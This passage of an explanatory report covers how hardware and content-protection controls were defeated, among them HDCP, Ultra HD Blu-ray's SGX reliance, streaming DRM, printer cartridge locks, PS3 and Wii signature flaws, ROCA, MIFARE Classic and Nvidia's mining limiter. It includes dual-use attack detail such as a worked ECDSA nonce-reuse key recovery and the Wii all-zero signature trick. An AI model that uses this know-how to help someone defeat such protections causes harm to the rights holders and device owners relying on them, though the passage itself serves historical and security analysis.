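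An attacker might not have to open any devices. Manufacturers could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, and at that rate 40 sets cost $64. Crosby and colleagues wrote that the authority in essence "sells a large portion of its master secret to every HDCP licensee".

HDCP included a list of revoked devices, but anyone with the matrix could create new keys that were not on it. A fake screen could even send the player's own public number back to it and calculate the matching private numbers, because HDCP did not require devices to check for a repeated number. If the authority had signed every public number, attackers could not have invented new ones, but they could still have copied existing devices and eavesdropped on the cable.

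HDCP's designers told Crosby and colleagues that the system had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a digital circuit. The researchers estimated that a secure version would need under 30,000. Felten noted in Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* that an advanced processor of the time had tens of millions. Keeping the system that small looks like a very poor choice in hindsight. Even careful manufacturers could not have fixed the flaw, because it was in the design they all had to follow.

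### What happened when the master key appeared

Companies built HDCP into millions of televisions and players anyway. In September 2010 somebody posted the master matrix online without explaining how they got it. Intel confirmed it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. But the company said HDCP was still effective, because making a chip that used the matrix would be complex and expensive.

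Tim Güneysu, a researcher at Ruhr-Universität Bochum in Germany, and Benno Lomb, a final-year student, bypassed HDCP without making a chip. The university's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011) describes how they used a commercial board with a programmable chip, at a cost of about €200. They placed the board between a Blu-ray player and a screen, decrypted the picture and sent it to a screen without HDCP.

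Huang, who had recorded the first Xbox's secret code, found a way to use the master key without decrypting anyone's film. bunnie studios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* describes a box on the cable that works out the shared key from the two public numbers. The box then replaces selected pixels with its own, encrypted in the same way, for example to show a line of text messages across a television programme. The screen accepts the new pixels because HDCP does not check the picture for changes. Such a check would have required better cables, because cheap ones introduce errors that viewers don't notice.

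Güneysu thought the attack was of little interest to pirates, who had simpler methods. A two-hour film in uncompressed high definition at 60 frames a second takes up about 2.7 terabytes, or about 370 megabytes per second, and a pirate would have to compress it again. Copying the disc was faster and gave a better picture.

Felten had a different explanation for why the industry kept a system it had known since 2001 to be weak. In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, he described HDCP as more a tool for shaping the electronics market than a security system. Manufacturers who wanted keys had to sign a licence and follow its rules, and American law restricted the sale of devices that got around the encryption, however weak it was. He expected the large manufacturers to keep paying for licences after the leak. If control over manufacturers was the main aim, HDCP partly succeeded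 even though its cryptography failed completely.

HDCP 2 was a new design that replaced the master matrix with standard public-key cryptography. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined weaknesses in it in *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (Cryptography Engineering, 2012), and version 2.2 then corrected them.

Older televisions created a further problem because they supported only HDCP 1. Some companies sold converters that accept an HDCP 2.2 signal as a licensed screen would and send it on under HDCP 1.4, which anyone with the leaked matrix can decrypt. The converters exploit the industry's need to support equipment that people already own, so they don't have to break the new cryptography. Warner Bros. and the HDCP licensing company sued one converter maker at the end of 2015, and the parties later settled.

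### Ultra HD Blu-ray and Intel SGX

Ultra HD Blu-ray went on sale in 2016 with a new version of AACS, and the industry tried to fix the weakness of PC players with hardware. A PC could officially play the discs only if its processor had Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which set aside an area of memory that other programs and even the operating system cannot read. The player program kept its keys in that memory. The PC also needed HDCP 2.2.

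This did not keep the discs secure for long. By the end of 2017, people had published keys for dozens of Ultra HD films, and unlicensed programs could copy the films. In 2022 academic researchers used flaws in SGX to extract the keys from CyberLink's PowerDVD, the main licensed player for PCs.

By then Intel had already begun removing SGX from its consumer processors. Intel states that Ultra HD Blu-ray discs cannot play on eleventh-generation or newer Core processors. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-ray playback on PCs* (2022) reports that CyberLink told customers continued support on new PCs was no longer feasible. People who used unlicensed copying programs did not need SGX, so its removal mainly affected customers who had followed the rules.

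### Streaming

Streaming services have an advantage over disc makers because every player has to contact a server before it can show a film. Most services use Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady or Apple's FairPlay. With Widevine and PlayReady, a device identifies itself to a licence server using its own secret key, and the server returns the film's key in a form that only that device can open. If a device's key leaks, the service can immediately refuse further requests from that device, without giving manufacturers 90 days' notice or pressing new discs.

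Both systems come in stronger and weaker versions. At Widevine's highest level, L1, a protected part of the device's processor decrypts and handles the video. At the lowest level, L3, ordinary software does this, using deliberately confusing code meant to hide its keys. Services cannot easily abandon the many PCs and cheap phones that only support L3, so they usually send those devices lower-resolution video. An attacker who breaks L3 on one of them then doesn't get the best copy.

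Researchers have broken the software versions of both Widevine and PlayReady. In January 2019 the security researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken Widevine L3 after a few evenings' work. He used fault injection, but needed no laser or voltage glitch, because an attacker can cause errors in a PC program by changing its memory. In 2024 the Polish company Security Explorations showed that it could extract the keys to films on several large services from PlayReady's software version on Windows.

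The hardware versions are harder to attack, but researchers and pirates have extracted keys from some devices that use them. Pirates have a reason to keep these keys private, as SlySoft did, because a service will block a key once it learns of the leak. High-resolution copies of streamed films still circulated in 2025 and 2026, so at least some pirates could get past the stronger protection or capture the picture after it was decrypted. Streaming services can revoke a leaked key much faster than AACS could, but a pirate needs a working key only long enough to copy the film.

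## What happened to the locks on printer cartridges?

Printer makers, like console makers, often sell the machine cheaply and earn their money afterwards. Tom's Guide's *Canon printer ink foul-up forces users to go rogue* describes how Canon, HP, Brother and others sell cheap printers that accept only cartridges carrying the maker's own chip. The chip is there to keep out rival ink sellers and companies that refill used cartridges, both of which can charge less because they never had to subsidise a printer.

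A company, rather than the printer's owner, usually attacks the chip. It then sells cartridges that get past the lock, and the owner only has to click one into place.

### How a printer checks a cartridge

In a typical design, the printer and the cartridge chip share a secret key. The printer sends the chip a random number, and the chip hashes the number together with the key and returns the result, called a message authentication code. The printer does the same calculation and compares the two results. A recorded answer can't be reused because the next random number will be different.

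*Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, describes the lock that Lexmark used in its laser printers. The cartridge's chip and the printer each calculated a code from data in the chip's memory, using SHA-1, a public hash function. If the codes differed, the printer showed an error message and would not work. The printer repeated the check whenever someone switched it on or opened and shut its door.

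The printer then copied a program from the chip that used the force needed to turn a wheel in the cartridge to estimate how much toner was left. The program took up 37 or 55 bytes, depending on the printer model, and the court noted that the name of the case would take up more space than that. The printer also checked the program against a checksum stored on the chip and stopped if the two did not match.

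Lexmark used the chips to enforce the conditions of a discount. Business customers could buy a cheaper "Prebate" cartridge if they agreed, under terms printed on the box, to use it once and return it to Lexmark. They could also pay full price for a cartridge that anyone was allowed to refill.

### Lexmark's lawsuits

Static Control, a North Carolina company with about 1,000 employees, sold a replacement chip called SMARTEK to firms that refilled Prebate cartridges. It advertised that it had broken Lexmark's secret code, and that even the fastest computer would need years to try every 8-byte combination. There are 2⁶⁴ combinations, so a computer testing a billion per second would need about 585 years, and Static Control must have obtained what it needed some other way. It could have looked in either the chip or the printer, because both had to be able to calculate the same code.

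Lexmark sued Static Control in December 2002, accusing it of copying the toner program and violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that bans selling products that get around controls on access to copyrighted works. Static Control (2003) replied that the case had nothing to do with copyright, quoting Lexmark's own statement that the check existed "to prevent unauthorized toner cartridges from being used".

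A district court ordered Static Control to stop selling the chips, but the appeals court lifted the order in October 2004. According to LexPlug's summary of the ruling, *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc*, copyright does not cover parts of a program that a competitor must copy to make a compatible product. The DMCA claim failed because Lexmark's lock restricted customers from using its two programs but not from reading them. Neither was encrypted, so anyone who bought the printer and cartridge could read both directly from memory.

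Static Control had meanwhile redesigned its chips and filed its own suit to have them declared legal. Lexmark responded with patent claims, according to the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Static Control v. Lexmark Int'l* (2012).

Lexmark also used patents against companies that refilled its discount cartridges, which it by then sold as "Return Program" cartridges at about 20% off. A chip on these cartridges blocked reuse once the toner ran out, but refillers found a way around it, according to NDTexBlog. Lexmark's agreements were with the original buyers, so it could not sue refillers for breach of contract. Instead, it sued one refiller, Impression Products, for patent infringement.

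On 30 May 2017 the Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark by seven votes to one (SCOTUSblog, *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc*). The Court held that a company that sells a patented product uses up, or "exhausts", its patent rights in that item, whatever conditions it attaches and wherever it makes the sale. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017) notes that Lexmark could still try to enforce its contracts, though this might be difficult in practice.

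These rulings made it much safer to sell replacement chips and refilled cartridges in the United States, but did not require printer makers to accept these products, so makers could keep adding locks.

### HP's updates and the replies

HP could change the lock after selling the printer, and in 2016 it did so on a large scale, using a feature it calls Dynamic Security. Fortune (2016) reports that HP apparently sent out the update in March but did not activate the block until September. On 13 September, printers across several OfficeJet ranges stopped accepting certain rival cartridges. HP said the feature blocked some cartridges with "cloned security chips", even if they had worked before.

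The six-month delay probably made the block more effective. A clone maker that tested its chips against the new firmware in the spring would have found nothing wrong and kept selling them all summer. DirecTV had used a similar delay against hacked satellite cards.

Customers were angry, and about two weeks later HP promised an optional update that removed the block, according to Fortune. The settlement of the resulting lawsuits barred HP from reactivating Dynamic Security in the affected printers and created a $1.5 million fund for their owners. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval* (2019), filed by the owners' lawyers, Girard Sharp, says that more than two million owners received notice by email. The fund came to less than a dollar per notified owner, although only those who made a claim would share it.

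HP kept using Dynamic Security in other printers, and clone makers organised to respond. Apex, a Chinese chip company, began tracking firmware updates for eight printer brands. It counted 627 in 2016, ten of which locked out replacement chips, according to RTM World's *Updated App Solution for Firmware Upgrades*.

The Recycler's *Apex chips beat HP's latest firmware update* (2020) gives Apex's account of one round:

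- On 17 March 2020, at 5pm, HP released firmware that made every compatible chip on the market for two series of ink cartridges fail in updated printers.
- On 18 March, Apex detected the change and started work.
- On 19 March, it launched a new chip and began production.
- On 20 March, it released a fix for finished cartridges, which its customers could install with a small device and an internet connection.

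Other companies have reported responding even faster. Chipjet said it had updated its chips the same day it noticed a change to a Samsung printer in April 2022 (RTM World's *Chipjet Responds to Samsung Firmware Updates*). That October, Zhono said it had responded to an HP update in four hours (The Recycler's *Zhono navigates latest HP firmware update*, 2022).

All these times come from the clone makers' own announcements, which are a form of advertising. A company that took two months would have had little reason to publicise it. Getting a fix to customers also takes longer than writing it. Static Control, which by then belonged to the same group as Apex, did not announce until 26 March 2020 that it had started shipping chips that worked with HP's new firmware (The Recycler's *Static chips work after latest HP update* (2020)).

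### How do clone makers learn the secrets?

Very little is public about how clone makers get past the locks. A clone maker that published its methods would help its competitors, show the printer maker what to fix and possibly supply evidence for a lawsuit. Researchers' methods of opening chips and measuring their power use would work on cartridge chips in principle, but there is no good public evidence of which ones clone makers use on the stronger chips.

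A clone chip only has to give the same responses as the original, so clone makers do not necessarily copy the original circuit. RTM World's *Acquisition Continues to Stun the Aftermarket* says clone makers need their own patented chip designs to keep up with changes by printer makers. Engineers can take six or seven months to work out whether such a chip infringes a patent.

Zhono replied so quickly that it had probably extracted the important secrets earlier and only had to correct how its chip responded to a new query. Four hours is too short to open and analyse an unfamiliar security chip. Tarnovsky needed at least six months to do that with Infineon's. The firmware may also help cloners, since it has to contain the new check.

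If the printer maker uses public-key signatures, the printer holds no secret, so an attacker has to extract a private key from a genuine cartridge chip. But one extracted key could work in many cloned cartridges until the maker blocked it, and a printer that is offline or never updated would keep accepting it even then.

### What the updates achieve

Genuine cartridges already in shops and homes have to keep working, so any new check HP introduces can test only for things their chips can already do. BSkyB's countermeasures against clone cards worked the same way. A clone that imitates the original chip completely will pass every future test.

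Some clone chips imitate the originals closely enough to keep working after a firmware update without any changes. Static Control said in May 2019 that HP's latest firmware had not affected its chips for one series of cartridges (The Recycler's *Latest firmware update does not affect Static chips* (2019)). When HP updated printers that use its 953 cartridges on 25 July 2024, compatible chips up to version A71 stopped working, but version A72 and later kept working, according to Internet Ink's *HP 953 Printer Ink Cartridges July 2024 Firmware Update* (2024). Internet Ink, which sells these cartridges, also tells its customers to turn off automatic updates. A printer works without them, whereas a satellite receiver needs the broadcaster's signal.

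Each update makes the clone makers pay the fixed cost *F* again, but they have steady sales to fund it, and a few days of engineering adds little to the cost of each cartridge when spread over many. Apex can also update its chips in the field, much as HP updates its printers. Unlike pay-TV pirates, who risked arrest, clone makers mainly risk a patent suit. HP brought one against Apex in October 2014 and later dropped it.

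Apex became rich enough to buy its opponents. It bought Static Control in May 2015 and agreed to buy Lexmark the following year, according to ENX Magazine's *Lexmark Acquired by Apex* (2016). Lexmark and Static Control, by then owned by the same group, ended their 15-year litigation in August 2017, according to Actionable Intelligence. Xerox bought Lexmark from that group and its partners in July 2025 in a $1.5 billion deal (Xerox, 2025).

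HP has kept issuing the updates anyway. They may benefit HP without stopping the clones for long, because they ruin some of the stock that clone makers and shops have already bought and make customers doubt that a cheap cartridge will work. HP tells its support staff to say that it cannot guarantee other companies' chips will work now or in the future.

The updates also lost HP some trust. In 2016 the writer and activist Cory Doctorow criticised the company for delivering the block in what looked like a security update. He argued that people who learn to mistrust such updates may leave their printers open to attack.

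### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

Courts have done little to stop the practice. In 2025 a judge approved the settlement of another lawsuit, over an HP update from 2020. TechSpot reports that HP agreed to pay $725,000 in legal fees and expenses and small sums to the customers who had brought the case, but nothing to the other affected customers. HP did not admit wrongdoing.

Under HP's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), owners of 21 LaserJet models can decline updates that contain Dynamic Security, which the agreement defines as "authentication checks that change over time". HP only has to keep offering this choice for one year on 17 models and four years on the other four. The agreement mostly requires HP to "continue" things it was already doing.

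A trade group for cartridge refillers says HP released firmware on 29 January 2026 that disabled some refilled cartridges in 11 printer models (RTM World's *I-ITC Claims HP Firmware Update Disabled Select Cartridges*). One of the models had been on sale for nearly nine years. HP says Dynamic Security, its cartridge lock, protects customers from counterfeits and possible cyberattacks.

The trade group argued that the update conflicted with EPEAT 2.0, a voluntary environmental standard launched in December 2025. According to TechSpot, printers certified under it must not block refilled cartridges, whoever refilled them. But one of the three ways to comply is for the printer maker to sell refilled cartridges itself, which may leave room to keep blocking other companies' chips. A maker can also stay out of the scheme. When TechSpot reported on the dispute, none of the 163 products certified under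 the new standard were printers.

### Canon runs out of chips

In December 2021 Canon had to get around its own cartridge checks because a worldwide chip shortage had left it without enough components for its toner. It began selling toner without them for some of its office printers, which treated these genuine cartridges as faulty. *Interim Toner*, a Canon support page, listed the button that would dismiss the warning on each model ("Close", "I Agree" or "OK"). Customers who pressed "Cancel" had to remove and reinsert the toner.

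Canon said print quality would not suffer, although the printer might show the toner level dropping straight from 100% to 0%. It told its dealers the arrangement would last until chip supplies recovered. By then, Canon itself had told customers that the printers worked without the chip.

The check on these models was weaker than Lexmark's or HP's because customers could easily dismiss the warning and keep printing. It gave Canon little protection against rivals, but with a stricter lock, Canon would have had to change the firmware in its customers' printers or stop supplying them with toner. Canon's ordinary laser and inkjet printers were not part of the arrangement.

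## Were most breaks caused by mistakes in implementing cryptography?

Engineers often say that attackers rarely defeat a cipher's mathematics and usually find a mistake in the code around it. The first Xbox fits this claim, because Microsoft used ciphers for purposes they could not serve. HDCP and the DVD cipher CSS do not, because the designs themselves were weak.

### The PlayStation 3 signatures

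Sony's PlayStation 3, launched in 2006, had signed and encrypted software, a hypervisor and a separate security processor. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), a talk at a German hacker conference, described how these layers had failed. A USB device called PSJailbreak had already taken over the console's operating system. The hypervisor was still intact, but it did not check whether code was genuine, so people could play copied games.

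The group then attacked the loaders, the programs that decrypt each stage of the console's software. A loader copied a list of banned software into its protected memory without checking the length given in the list. An overlong list overwrote the loader's code, which let the group obtain Sony's decryption keys. They could now read Sony's software but still could not sign their own.

Sony signed its software with ECDSA, the scheme that the YubiKey also uses, in which every signature (*r*, *s*) needs a fresh secret nonce *k*. The number *r* depends only on the nonce, so two signatures with the same *r* reveal that the signer used a nonce twice. If *d* is the private key and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the hashes of the two signed files, the signatures satisfy two equations:

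*s*₁*k* = *h*₁ + *rd* (mod *n*)

*s*₂*k* = *h*₂ + *rd* (mod *n*)

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key and leaves the nonce, *k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂). The private key can then be calculated from the nonce as *d* = (*s*₁*k* − *h*₁)/*r*, as it was for the YubiKey.

For example, take *n* = 23, *r* = 9, *h*₁ = 4, *h*₂ = 11, *s*₁ = 18 and *s*₂ = 1. The difference between the hashes is −7, which is the same as 16 modulo 23, and the difference between *s*₁ and *s*₂ is 17. The attacker needs a *k* for which 17*k* leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. This gives *k* = 5, because 17 × 5 = 85 = 3 × 23 + 16. Then *s*₁*k* − *h*₁ is 90 − 4 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17. Since 9 × 7 = 63 also leaves 17, the private key is 7. Real keys are far longer, but a computer does the same calculation instantly.

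Prado writes that Sony used one constant nonce for every signature. In an online discussion, Grieu quotes a comment that each key instead had its own fixed nonce, as if Sony's programmers had mistaken the nonce for part of the key. Either mistake exposes the private key.

The mistake was in the software Sony used to sign its releases. The consoles checked the signatures as intended, so a better chip would not have helped. The hacker George Hotz published a private key, and Prado reports that Sony sued him and later settled. Sony could not easily revoke the key because the root of trust in consoles already sold relied on it.

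The same error has turned up since. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA*, a presentation by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the company CryptoExperts, covers about 313,000 ECDSA certificates from Cisco firewalls. About 26% of them had repeated nonces.

### The Wii's signature check

Nintendo signed the software for its Wii console with RSA. To check a signature, the console raised it to a public power and took the remainder after dividing by a public number. For a genuine signature, the result was fixed padding followed by the file's hash. The console then computed the file's hash itself and compared the two hashes.

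*Console Hacking 2008* (marcan and bushing, 2008) reports that Nintendo's code ignored the padding and compared the hashes with a function meant for text. In the C programming language, a zero byte marks the end of text, so the function stops there. If both hashes begin with a zero byte, the function treats both as empty text and reports a match without checking the other 19 bytes.

An attacker could therefore submit an all-zero signature. Zero raised to any power is zero, so the console computed an expected hash of all zeros. The attacker then changed unimportant bytes in the file until its real hash also began with a zero byte. One hash in 256 does, so this took 256 attempts on average, which a PC can make almost instantly. The all-zero signature would have failed if Nintendo's code had checked the padding.

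To find the bug, the hackers first had to read the Wii's software. The console could also run games for its predecessor, the GameCube, and it did not clear most of its memory when it switched to GameCube mode. GameCube software could access only a small part of the memory, but the hackers changed which part by interfering with the memory chip's address wires. They copied everything in the memory, including the console's keys.

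The hackers first showed unsigned code running in December 2007, and Nintendo took until October 2008 to correct nearly all of the affected software. It could not correct one early start-up program in consoles already sold, because each console held a permanent hash of that program. By late 2010, bushing and colleagues counted 30 million Wiis with vulnerable start-up code, out of 73 million sold.

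### ROCA and the shortcut to prime numbers

A smart card finds the two secret primes for an RSA key by testing one candidate after another, which is slow. Infineon sped up the search with a method called Fast Prime. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the method dates to 2000, and the company began using it about ten years later. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified it, and nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification.

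In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that all of these primes had the same form:

*p* = *bM* + (65537*ᵃ* mod *M*)

Here *M* is the product of the smallest primes, from 2 up to 167 for a 512-bit key, and only *a* and *b* vary. A number of this form is never divisible by any of those primes, so it is more likely to be prime, and the card needs fewer attempts to find one. But *M* is almost as large as the prime being generated, which leaves little room for *a* and *b* to vary. In a 512-bit key, only 99 of each prime's 256 bits are random.

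The public key also shows that the card used this method. Suppose *M* were 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Large primes can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12. The product of two such primes, which is part of the public key, also leaves one of those 12 remainders. Only a quarter of ordinary keys would do so by chance. With the real *M* for 512-bit keys, the chance falls to 1 in 2¹⁵⁴.

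To recover the primes, Nemec and colleagues used a known method that can compute a whole prime from about half its bits. A correct guess of *a* supplies those bits, but *a* had far too many possible values to try. They therefore replaced *M* with one of its smaller divisors, which still supplied enough bits and required far fewer guesses.

*ROCA* (2017), the disclosure page from Nemec and colleagues' laboratory, CRoCS, estimated that the rented computer time needed to break a key would cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. The attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the device. Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. It did not affect the basic key that identifies an Infineon TPM, because Infineon generated that key in the factory by a slower method.

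The researchers found the flaw through statistics on many keys, without opening a chip or seeing Infineon's code. After the researchers announced some details, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange rebuilt the attack within a week and made it faster, as they describe on blog.cr.yp.to (2017).

ROCA is hard to classify. The fault was in the method Infineon's designers created for choosing primes, but RSA itself was sound, and the code apparently did what the designers intended.

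### MIFARE Classic and its secret cipher

People used the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card from NXP, to open office doors and pay for journeys in London and the Netherlands. About 200 million were in use in 2008, by NXP's figures. The card relied on a secret cipher, CRYPTO1, with a key of only 48 bits.

Keeping the Mifare Classic cipher secret protected its short key. Meijer and Verdult (2015), in *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards*, calculate that testing every key against a real card would take more than 44,000 years. But anyone who knew the cipher could test keys on their own hardware, and in 2007 two researchers estimated that a $100 device would take about a week.

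Two groups worked out the cipher. Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, reconstructed it from images of the silicon. Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008), in *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, used a €40 device that imitated a card and recorded how genuine readers responded. By changing one bit of the cipher's 48-bit internal state at a time, they found that only 20 of the bits directly affected the output. Weaknesses in the function that combined those bits let the group recover a key in less than a second, after one or two attempted exchanges with a reader.

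The cards also had implementation mistakes. For example, their random numbers came from a 16-bit generator that restarted whenever the card received power, so an attacker could predict them. Attackers used such mistakes to extract keys from a card without a genuine reader. Manufacturers then fixed the mistakes in hardened cards that still worked with the old readers.

The hardened cards provided a rare direct test of whether the implementation was to blame. Meijer and Verdult broke them too, using only weaknesses in the cipher. The attack took a few minutes of wireless contact and about five minutes on a laptop. The attacker had to know one of the card's keys in advance, but most systems left some keys at their factory settings. The only real remedy was a different protocol, which meant upgrading the readers as well as the cards.

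### A survey of attacks on circuit boards

Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and classified them by what the designers had failed to do. Their summary has 39 entries, some of which cover several attacks or belong to more than one class:

| What the designers failed to do | Entries |
|---|---|
| Check that stored code or data is genuine | 14 |
| Encrypt secrets that leave the chip | 8 |
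| Check the identity of a connected component | 5 |
| Check incoming data for changes | 8 |
| Restrict what untrusted devices can do | 5 |
| Nothing, because security architecture could not have helped | 9 |

The survey marks only ten of its 39 entries, about a quarter, as implementation mistakes, and one more as a mixture of design and implementation failures. In 20 others, the security architecture was missing or inadequate. No security architecture could have helped against another seven, such as a USB device that destroys a computer with high voltage. The last entry, a spy chip alleged by Bloomberg, was described in too little detail to classify.

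Many of these systems had no defence to implement badly. Some voting machines ran whatever was in their memory chips, so researchers were able to make one play chess. Attestation on some PCs failed because the designers wrongly assumed that the TPM and the processor would always restart together. As a PC starts, it sends the TPM a hash of each program it loads, and the TPM later signs this record. An attacker who restarts only the TPM can send it the hashes of approved software, and it will sign the false record with its genuine key.

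Implementation mistakes matter most in products that were seriously designed to keep out attackers with physical access. The only such products in the survey were the two early Xbox consoles and some small chips that were broken by voltage glitches. The consoles account for ten entries, of which the survey classes six as implementation mistakes and a seventh as partly one.

### Sorting the breaks by cause

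The table below sorts 33 breaks of consoles, cards, discs and chips by the fault designers would have had to fix to prevent each one. It leaves out printer cartridges because clone makers do not publish their methods.

| Cause | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weak algorithm | CSS; HDCP 1; MIFARE Classic; VideoCrypt's picture scrambling; the DS5002FP's memory encryption | 5 |
| Flawed implementation of cryptography | First Xbox's start-up checks; Xbox 360 timing attack; Wii; PlayStation 3; ROCA; EUCLEAK | 6 |
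| Flawed implementation of other code | First Xbox's saved games; Xbox 360 hypervisor in 2006; Bad Update; Switch boot ROM; PlayStation 4 kernel | 5 |
| Exposed key or interface | First Xbox's key on the circuit board; Xbox 360 disc drives; BSkyB's 09 card; Blu-ray software players; Widevine L3 | 5 |
| Physical attack on sound code | Infineon's SLE 66PE; KeeLoq; MIFARE DESFire; 3G and 4G SIM cards; RP2350; Xbox 360 reset glitch; revised Switch; Xbox One | 8 |
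| Bypass without a break | First PlayStation's disc check; pay-TV card sharing; restreaming; HDCP 2.2 converters | 4 |

Mistakes in implementing cryptography did not cause most of the breaks, if "implementing cryptography" means writing the code for it. They caused six of the 33, or 18%. Mistakes in other code caused another five, bringing the total to 11, or a third.

Implementation failures caused 24 of the 33 breaks, or 73%, under a broader definition that counts any leaked key or successful glitch as a failure, even if the program is correct. Many people would use that definition. Harrison and colleagues, for instance, count the Xbox 360's reset glitch as an implementation mistake, because Microsoft's code made a simple comparison that one fault could defeat. ROCA could equally count as a weak algorithm.

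These percentages are rough. They cover only documented breaks, which leaves out those that pirates kept secret, and five of the cases come from the Xbox 360 alone. Each break also counts equally, whether it affected millions of devices or was done in a laboratory.

The other half of the claim, that ciphers resist attack, is true of published standards. None of these attackers broke AES, RSA or triple DES mathematically. All five weak algorithms were proprietary, and the designers of CSS and MIFARE Classic had relied partly on secrecy. A company that uses standard cryptography can largely rule out weak algorithms, the first cause in the table, but this does not address the other causes.

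### Can verification or AI code review prevent these mistakes?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. It could have caught the Wii's faulty comparison, or the Xbox 360 hypervisor's failure to check all 64 bits of a number. It would not necessarily have caught ROCA, since a correct program for Fast Prime still produces weak keys. It would have caught EUCLEAK only if the specification had covered timing, and the PlayStation 3 failure only if Sony had also verified the software in its offices.

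A proof also depends on an accurate model of the hardware. One flaw in the first Xbox arose because Microsoft expected the Intel processor to crash in a situation where it kept running. Researchers have extended formal methods to check whether circuits resist faults, but the resulting proofs cover only the faults that the model includes. The RP2350's designers did not foresee that its memory would keep returning a guard value after losing power.

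There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how much formal verification or AI review has improved controls of this kind. The best indirect evidence is that the published breaks of the RP2350 and Xbox One boot ROMs, which are small and heavily examined, were all physical. Careful checking can apparently remove most ordinary mistakes from a program of a few dozen kilobytes, leaving attackers with physical methods that cost more per device.

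Mistakes are harder to eliminate from larger programs. Bad Update exploited the Xbox 360's hypervisor in 2025, nearly two decades after the console's launch, and Sony was still fixing serious flaws in the PlayStation 5 in October 2026. AI review should help most with these larger programs, because the maker can correct them after sale.

AI also helps attackers, as it did when Markus Gaasedelen used it to write simulators of the Xbox One's boot ROM. A boot ROM can't be patched, so its maker has to find any mistakes before manufacture, with the tools available then. Attackers can keep examining the same code with better tools for as long as the chip stays in use.

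## Have limits on graphics cards and server processors held?

Graphics cards and server processors, like AI chips, have to run whatever programs their owners write, whereas a console runs only the programs its maker allows. A limit on such a card or processor therefore has to block some uses without hindering the others.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Miners earn coins by repeating one calculation as fast as possible, which graphics cards do well. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 that February with a limiter, later called Lite Hash Rate, that halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. TechPowerUp says the limiter detected workloads typical of mining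 and lowered the chip's clock speed.

The limiter relied partly on the driver, the program through which a computer uses the card. Nvidia told reporters that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* explains that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware had to complete a secure handshake.

Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally defeated its own limiter. *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (Tyson, 2021) describes reports from 15 March that a test version of the driver, 470.05, let some users mine Ethereum at full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver and said it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development", as quoted in TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* But people had already downloaded copies, and the handshake did not block them because the driver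 was Nvidia's own.

Nvidia released a corrected driver on 29 April. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reports that cards shipped from mid-May would not work with older drivers. Cards already sold could still use the leaked version. Nvidia also extended the limiter to most of its other cards that May.

By August 2021, mining software could reach about 70% of full speed on the limited cards. On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that it had reached 100%, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* lists two exceptions, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080.

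Independent testers measured 117 million hashes per second on an unlocked RTX 3080 Ti, up from between 85 and 88 million, although PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* mentions owners of other cards who saw no improvement. The unlock did not cover the RTX 3050 and the 12GB RTX 3080, which used a third version of the limiter. NiceHash later unlocked 90% of those cards' mining performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

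The revised limiter still held Ethereum mining to about half speed for three months and about 70% for another nine, so a miner lost roughly 35% of a card's potential output over the first year. The full bypass came only four months before Ethereum stopped using mining. Cibean already expected that change in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*.

The limiter had a basic difficulty: it had to detect a calculation's purpose from its pattern. Nvidia could not slow down every heavy calculation, because games need them too, but a narrow rule left other profitable uses open. Tyson reports that in some of the supposed hacks of March 2021, miners were collecting a different coin. Miners could later use the card's full capacity by mining two currencies at once.

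Miners also knew immediately whether a change had worked, because the card sped up. Any limit that depends on classifying workloads has the same weakness if users can alter the workload, try again and see the result.

### Fixed limits and paid features

A fixed limit on a chip's speed or memory doesn't depend on detecting what the chip is being used for. Nvidia put such limits on the CMP 170HX, a card it sold to cryptocurrency miners from 2021. The card contains the same silicon as the A100, a data-centre chip for AI, but Nvidia disabled most of its memory and severely restricted its general computing.

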